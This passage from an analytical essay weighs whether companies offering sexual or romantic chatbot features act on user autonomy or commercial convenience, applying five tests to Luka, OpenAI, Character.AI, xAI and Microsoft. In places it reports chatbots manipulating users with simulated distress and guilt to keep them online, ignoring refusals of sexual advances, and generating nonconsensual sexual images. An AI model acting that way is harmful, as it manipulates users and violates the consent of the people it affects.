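Another reply is that many users say they benefit. In Elon University's survey, 77% of people who use AI socially or emotionally said they often or sometimes felt better afterwards, and 16% said they felt worse. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants reported fewer symptoms of mental illness. Even *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), a paper mainly about the dangers, lists increased autonomy among the possible benefits.

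People who get nothing out of a chatbot tend to stop using it, so surveys of current users probably overstate its benefits. But there are too many favorable reports to dismiss, and they offer a positive reason to build the product, which the argument from autonomy lacks. Unlike Kuyda's standard for "marrying" a chatbot, that argument doesn't depend on whether users end up happier, so the reports don't strengthen it.

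The most persuasive reply is that removing the feature would be unfair to the majority. Suppose that the ratio found by Kirk and colleagues held for a romantic chatbot. Taking it away from 23 adults would spare one of them a mild form of dependence, but the other 22 would lose something they had chosen and gain nothing, so the harm would outweigh the benefit. Yet the same ratio would mean about 43,000 extra cases for every million users, too many for a company to ignore. The sensible response is to look for measures that help the few who are in trouble and take little away from most users.

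### What soft paternalism would allow

A soft paternalist could ask quite a lot of a company that offers sexual or romantic chat.

The most obvious measure is to leave sexual or romantic chat off until an adult asks for it. A single switch is too crude, because someone may want romance without explicit sex, sex without pictures, or sexual scenes only when they start them. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest letting users set firm limits in advance, which the chatbot remembers, and giving them a safeword that always ends a scene. They take these ideas from feminist work on affirmative consent, in which consent must be voluntary, informed, specific, reversible and easy to withhold.

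Replika already had relationship settings, downvotes and stop commands, and all of them failed some users, so a company should also have to show that its controls work. The farewell study's method would work for this test. A tester could have a language model refuse a chatbot's advances 200 times and count how often the chatbot continues.

Limits on persuasion are also compatible with respecting adults, because they restrict the company without taking away anything a user has asked for. A chatbot can say goodbye when a user leaves, without acting hurt to keep them online, and it need not interrupt an intimate scene to ask for payment. De Freitas would similarly keep the features that make a companion comforting, such as constant availability and empathy, but remove simulated distress and guilt appeals when users try to leave.

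An adult might object that they want to roleplay with a jealous or clinging lover. The company can allow this if the user chooses it outside the story and has a command that ends the scene whatever the character says, so that the character's jealousy can't keep them from leaving.

Checks for distress are harder to get right. They are needed, since De Freitas notes audits in which companion apps often responded badly to users who mentioned depression or self-harm. A chatbot could drop its role when someone talks about suicide, or occasionally ask heavy users whether they are happy with how much time they spend on it. Some people would welcome this. In Elon University's survey, 20% had already used AI to assess whether their use of it was healthy. But such checks require software to monitor people's most private conversations for signs of trouble, and only 31% of those surveyed had a lot of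 trust that their chats were confidential. Frequent checks would also feel insulting to adults who are well.

Outside an emergency, then, the company should use a check to ask questions and give information, and let the person continue. If an adult understands the risk of dependence, has other options and still wants an erotic conversation every evening, cutting them off is hard paternalism, however worried the company may be. The case is different when the user wants to cut down. Someone who decides on Sunday that half an hour a night is enough, and knows they will want more by Wednesday, could ask the app to enforce that limit. Doing so on Wednesday would go against what they want at that moment, but it would follow a limit they set themselves.

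## How can a principle be told apart from a convenient reason?

Luka and OpenAI responded very differently to adults' wish for sexual chat, but that doesn't make either company inconsistent. They ran different products and could have reached opposite policies in good faith.

Comparing a company with itself is more useful. The facts may have changed between its actions at different times, however. Kuyda, for example, said that sexual chat became harder to control once generative models replaced scripts. Comparing two policies that a company held at the same time avoids this problem. OpenAI's January 2026 announcement allows one such comparison, because it cited adults' freedom while retiring GPT-4o. Luka's policies in February 2023 allow another, because the company was willing to let users choose their language model but not whether to have sexual conversations.

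These contrasts are grounds for suspicion, but the policies may differ in some way that justifies treating them differently.

### Five tests

Evidence helps to decide between the principle explanation and the convenience explanation only if it is more likely under one of them than under the other. In terms of odds:

odds for principle after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence under principle ÷ chance of the evidence under convenience)

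Suppose that 60% of companies committed to autonomy would keep offering some freedom after it became unprofitable, compared with 20% of other companies. (These numbers are invented.) If a company keeps offering it, the odds that the company is committed to autonomy triple, because 60 ÷ 20 = 3. If it stops, the odds only halve, because 40 ÷ 80 = ½. But if nearly every company of either kind would launch a popular and profitable feature, launching one barely changes the odds.

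An especially informative test is **whether a company keeps its principle when doing so hurts the company**, by reducing revenue, creating legal risk or damaging its reputation. While users' freedom and revenue favour the same policy, a company could adopt that policy for either reason. When the two conflict, a company that cites freedom only for convenience has no reason to give up the revenue. Failing this test doesn't prove insincerity, since people can sincerely believe in giving to charity and still stop when they lose their jobs.

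Another test is **whether the company applies the principle to similar cases that bring in no revenue**. If it cares about adults' choices, it should also respect their choice to turn flirting off or to write a grim story that advertisers would avoid. It is hard to decide which cases are similar, because a defender can nearly always find some difference. The defence is more believable if the company pointed out the difference before its critics complained.

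Another test is **whether users, regulators and investors hear the same reasons**. A company can give the reason it acted on to anyone, but if it picks reasons to suit its listeners, it will tend to tell users about their freedom, regulators about child safety and investors about growth. Some variation is innocent, because regulators ask about the law and users don't. Contradictions are suspicious, and so is leaving out a reason where it would matter most.

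**Whether the principle came before the product** matters because a company can't have invented a principle to promote a product it hadn't yet thought of. But a principle is easy to state, and companies plan products long before announcing them. An early statement therefore rules out only the crudest version of the convenience explanation.

The last test is **whether the company compensates people who relied on it, and which ones**. A company that takes their choices seriously should recognise that they lost something when it changed its mind, and try to make up for it even if they have no power over the company. A company acting for convenience also compensates people, but mainly those who might cancel, sue or complain.

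### The tests applied to Luka and OpenAI

In this table, "principle" means the evidence fits a commitment to user autonomy better than it fits concerns about revenue, law and reputation, and "convenience" means the reverse. "Undecided" means the evidence fits both about equally well, or another motive explains it as well as either does.

| Test | Luka | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did it keep the principle when that was costly? | **Undecided.** It gave up some revenue when it removed erotic roleplay, but for the sake of safety, not choice. | **Convenience.** It shelved erotica after investors questioned whether the gain was worth the risk. |
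| Did it apply the principle to similar cases that brought in no revenue? | **Convenience.** Some users who refused sexual messages kept getting them, and some got requests to pay. | **Undecided.** It defended dark fiction for adults, but retired GPT-4o without mentioning their freedom to choose it. |
| Did it give every audience the same reasons? | **Convenience.** It told users it was giving their partners back, and told the Garante it was restricting sexual chat. | **Undecided.** It gave the press both research and business reasons, but little is known about what it told investors. |
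| Did the principle come before the product? | **Undecided.** It allowed sexual chat before it charged for the app, but because users seemed to benefit. | **Principle.** It wrote in May 2024 that people should be able to use its services as they see fit. |
| Did it compensate people who relied on it? | **Undecided.** It restored the old chatbot for legacy users, but did not give refunds automatically. | **Convenience.** It restored GPT-4o within about a day, but only for paying subscribers. |

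Adding up the marks would be misleading because the tests overlap, and the evidence about GPT-4o counts in two of OpenAI's cells. The tests also differ in strength, since an act that hurts the company's own interests is better evidence than an early statement.

Luka rarely cited autonomy, so a mark for convenience in its column doesn't make the company a hypocrite. Some of the undecided cells in that column fit its concern for users' wellbeing quite well.

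### Luka's lost revenue and OpenAI's similar cases

If Kuyda was right that removing erotic roleplay cost Luka revenue, subscription income alone did not decide the policy. But convenience could still explain the removal, because it also reduced Luka's exposure to regulators and bad publicity. A company willing to put its users' autonomy ahead of its own interests would have kept erotic roleplay as an opt-in setting, with proper age checks, while the Garante was investigating. Luka instead offered to remove sexual conversations from the Italian version, although the Garante had not demanded their removal.

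Luka's decision to restore the old chatbot for legacy users is the best evidence that it acted on principle, because it gave people back what they had lost. But a company that feared losing its most loyal customers after six weeks of public anger would have done the same. Telling these motives apart would require knowing how Luka treated people who had suffered but posed no threat to it, such as those who had quietly left. Nothing public shows whether it tried to reach them.

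For OpenAI, the result of comparing similar cases depends on which cases one picks. Altman's example of letting adults write about a character's suicide supports the principle explanation, because that freedom brings in hardly any money and carries an obvious risk for a company that a dead teenager's parents had just sued. GPT-4o is evidence against that explanation, provided that choosing a model is similar to choosing a topic. OpenAI could reply that keeping an old model running costs money every month, while permitting a topic doesn't. That difference is real, but it is one of cost, and the test is meant to show what a company does when allowing a freedom is unprofitable.

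A better comparison is the version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which bars the chatbot from professing feelings for the user. Elgan complained that adults don't get this protection. An adult who wants that rule is directing their own life as much as one who wants erotica. Offering it to adults as a setting would take little work, since OpenAI has already built it, but it might reduce how much they use the app. Adding it would be better evidence of OpenAI's commitment to autonomy than another statement about freedom.

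### When a harm exception justifies a retreat

The mark for convenience in OpenAI's cost cell is the most disputable one in the table. OpenAI shelved erotica after its advisers had warned of dependence and its engineers had found the model writing about incest. Altman's principle always had an exception for harm, so a defender can say that the company was applying the principle.

The reply is right in general. A principle that no evidence could override would be a bad one, and critics who treat every retreat as proof of bad faith leave companies no honourable way to change their minds. But a company can also use a harm exception to disguise a commercial decision. It helps to ask whether the evidence was new, whether the company had said it would act on that kind of harm, and whether the retreat went further than the evidence required.

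The trouble with illegal scenes may have been new in early 2026, and it was serious. The worry about attachment was years old.

It is also doubtful that OpenAI had said it would act on attachment as a harm. An ordinary adult who becomes too fond of a chatbot is neither harming others nor in a mental health crisis, the two exceptions Altman made in October 2025. When OpenAI cited emotional attachment in March, it in effect returned to his broader September wording. It may have decided that the October wording was too permissive, but it did not say so, and users had reason to think that wording described the policy.

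OpenAI also put the whole plan on hold, although attachment is a stronger objection to erotic roleplay than to erotic short stories. It could have kept working towards stories alone, provided it could filter out illegal scenes. It did not say what research result would lead it to resume.

Business reasons explain this breadth more easily. The Next Web reports that closing the video app Sora that week also cost OpenAI a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. A company willing to lose that much to concentrate on business software would be unlikely to keep a feature its investors disliked.

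The cell would change if OpenAI published its research and its conditions for a launch, then launched once it met them, even if investors still objected. Giving up a principle under pressure is weaker evidence about a company's sincerity than keeping it, as the invented figures above illustrate, because many companies that sincerely cared about adult freedom would also have stopped in March 2026.

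### Character.AI, xAI and Microsoft

Comparing Luka and OpenAI with other companies can show whether policies on sexual chat tend to follow commercial pressure. If they do, companies that depend on investors, individual subscribers or corporate customers should end up with different rules. The comparison can't show whether Luka or OpenAI was sincere.

Character.AI was seeking investors in early 2023, and it removed pornographic content shortly before a large funding round. That timing would be expected if the company acted out of convenience, though it denied ever having supported such content.

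The denial and the removal are compatible if users were getting the chatbots to write such content against the rules, and the company then started enforcing those rules. There was demand for such content. Tong cites data from the analytics firm Similarweb showing that the website that sent Character.AI the most visitors catered to people with an erotic interest in being eaten. No public evidence shows that investors asked for the removal, so the argument that they did rests mostly on timing.

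In 2025 Character.AI's new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, wanted to relax the app's filter. CNN (2025) reports that he called it too strict about "things that are perfectly harmless", citing blood in vampire stories. The company was already facing a lawsuit from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with its chatbots. Loosening any filter during that lawsuit carried some risk, which is modest evidence that Anand believed what he said. But loosening it would also make the app more enjoyable to use.

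Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, describes Character.AI's approach to safety as deeply reactive. State attorneys general said in November 2026 that characters in some of its chats drew children and adults into explicit sexual conversations, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. If they are right, the company's claim that it never supported such content means little in practice, because its chatbots went on producing it.

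Character.AI's bankruptcy has since tested whether it will keep another of its promises when doing so could cost it money. The company wrote in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that it has since agreed to sell the app to a new company, Smirks and Pangs. The sale would include users' chat histories. A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to selling such private data and warned that the proposed contract did not require the buyer to honour existing privacy commitments.

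In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says the data must move with the platform so that people can keep their characters and conversations, and that accounts of users under 18 will not be transferred. Adults who are attached to a character may well want their data to move. Others told a chatbot things they wouldn't want a stranger to own. Respecting autonomy would mean asking each adult before the transfer.

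The court had scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. On 3 December the attorneys general asked for a week's delay, according to Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*.

xAI, which had given Grok its anime companion in 2025, chose the opposite policy on sexual content. By June 2026 two former employees estimated that pornographic images, roleplay and other adult content made up well over half of Grok's traffic, according to The Decoder's *Grok AI is reportedly a porn platform now*. The same article describes xAI as expanding into a gap that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google won't touch. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, reports that the papers for the stock market listing of SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, left out the part that adult content played in revenue. If that content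 mattered to the business, leaving it out does badly on the test of giving every audience the same account.

xAI's permissiveness could pass for respect for adults' choices if the only people affected were the users. But Grok also made sexual images of real people who had not agreed to them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated and posted about three million sexualised images on X in 11 days, more than 20,000 of which appeared to show children. In January 2026 Grok limited its image tools to subscribers. A company guided by autonomy would have started by protecting the people in the pictures, since their consent was missing whether or not the user had paid.

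Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. Virginia alleges that paying users could still produce such images and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The developer, which SpaceX renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, says it acted promptly when it learned of the misuse. Still, the permissive company in this comparison neglected other people's choices more clearly than the others did, so a loose rule on sexual content is poor evidence that a company respects autonomy.

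A week after Altman announced erotica for ChatGPT, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, said "That’s just not a service we’re going to provide" and left it to other companies, according to Fortune (2025). *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the draft code Microsoft published for its models in September 2026 also bars sexually explicit content. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

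Suleyman gave danger, not profit, as the reason for the refusal, and Microsoft has kept to it. But Microsoft now gives up little by doing so. The Straits Times' *Microsoft abandons personal AI chatbot race With Copilot reboot* reports that in September 2026 the company merged its personal assistant into a product for corporate customers, after relatively few people had adopted the personal version. An executive, Charles Lamanna, said that a personal companion is "just not what people want from Microsoft", although Suleyman had presented the assistant as "Your AI Companion" in April 2025.

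Microsoft's refusal to offer erotica in October 2025 is better evidence of principle than its later retreat from companions, because it was still trying to win personal users at the time and erotica might have attracted some. But Microsoft also sells software to employers and schools, which gave it a strong business reason to avoid erotica.

All three policies fit the companies' commercial pressures. Character.AI tightened its rules before a funding round, xAI loosened them while selling subscriptions to individuals, and Microsoft refused erotica while depending on corporate customers. This makes the convenience explanation more plausible for the industry in general, though three companies chosen for their differences are a small sample. Values can also shape a business, since people who dislike erotica may prefer to build office software and people who don't mind it may join xAI. Policy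 and profit would then match without the stated principle being a pretext.

### The tobacco industry's "freedom of choice"

The tobacco industry used the language of choice differently for different audiences. Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation*, found that cigarette companies rarely used the phrase "personal responsibility" and preferred "freedom of choice". Companies used "freedom of choice" in public relations to mean liberty and the right to smoke, and in court to mean that people who chose to smoke were solely to blame for their injuries.

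The tobacco companies' two positions were consistent, because someone with a right to take a risk may also have to bear the consequences. But one position protected the companies from regulation and the other from paying damages. *Understanding and Combatting Evolving Tobacco Personal Responsibility Messaging* (2012) argues that both positions were also deceptive, because they ignored how addiction, marketing and disinformation had undercut smokers' free choice.

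The timing also suggests that the tobacco industry's appeal to choice was a convenient reason. According to Berkeley Media Studies Group's *Food industry messaging pulled from Big Tobacco playbook*, the industry spoke of personal freedom in the early 1970s, when it was resisting regulation, and of informed choice by the 1980s, when smokers and their families were suing. Mejia, Dorfman and colleagues (2014) examined news coverage from 1966 to 1991 in *The Origins of Personal Responsibility Rhetoric in News Coverage* and date the regular use of such arguments to 1977. The companies had been selling cigarettes for decades by then, so the product came before the regular use of these arguments.

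The habit continued after those disputes. *Tobacco industry messaging around harm*, a study of company reports and press releases from 2011 to 2021, found that Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco used appeals to consumer choice to promote their newer products.

Luka's conduct resembles the courtroom half of this pattern. It told the Garante that users had consented to its handling of their intimate data by volunteering it to the chatbot. Kuyda also told Tong that users were never meant to get that involved with their chatbots, which places much of the responsibility on them. But Luka did not campaign publicly for users' freedom.

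OpenAI used the public half of this argument in Altman's posts. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, the company also argued that Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. That comes close to the tobacco companies' defence, although Raine was 16 and OpenAI had never claimed that teenagers should have an adult's freedom. OpenAI never released the adult mode, so no court has had to consider whether an adult who chose erotic conversations must accept the consequences.

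Companion chatbots differ from cigarettes in other ways. Around 90% of smokers in four English-speaking countries want to quit and regret having started, according to research cited in *Identifying misleading corporate narratives*, so their continued smoking is weak evidence of what they want. Nobody has found similar regret among users of companion chatbots, most of whom say in surveys that the conversations make them feel better. The evidence of dependence is also much weaker than for nicotine, and no public evidence suggests that Luka or OpenAI ran a disinformation campaign about the risks.

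The companies also acted differently once their products came under attack. Tobacco companies cited freedom of choice as a reason to keep selling cigarettes. OpenAI cited it when announcing plans for erotica, then dropped them, though no law required it to, saying it needed more research first.
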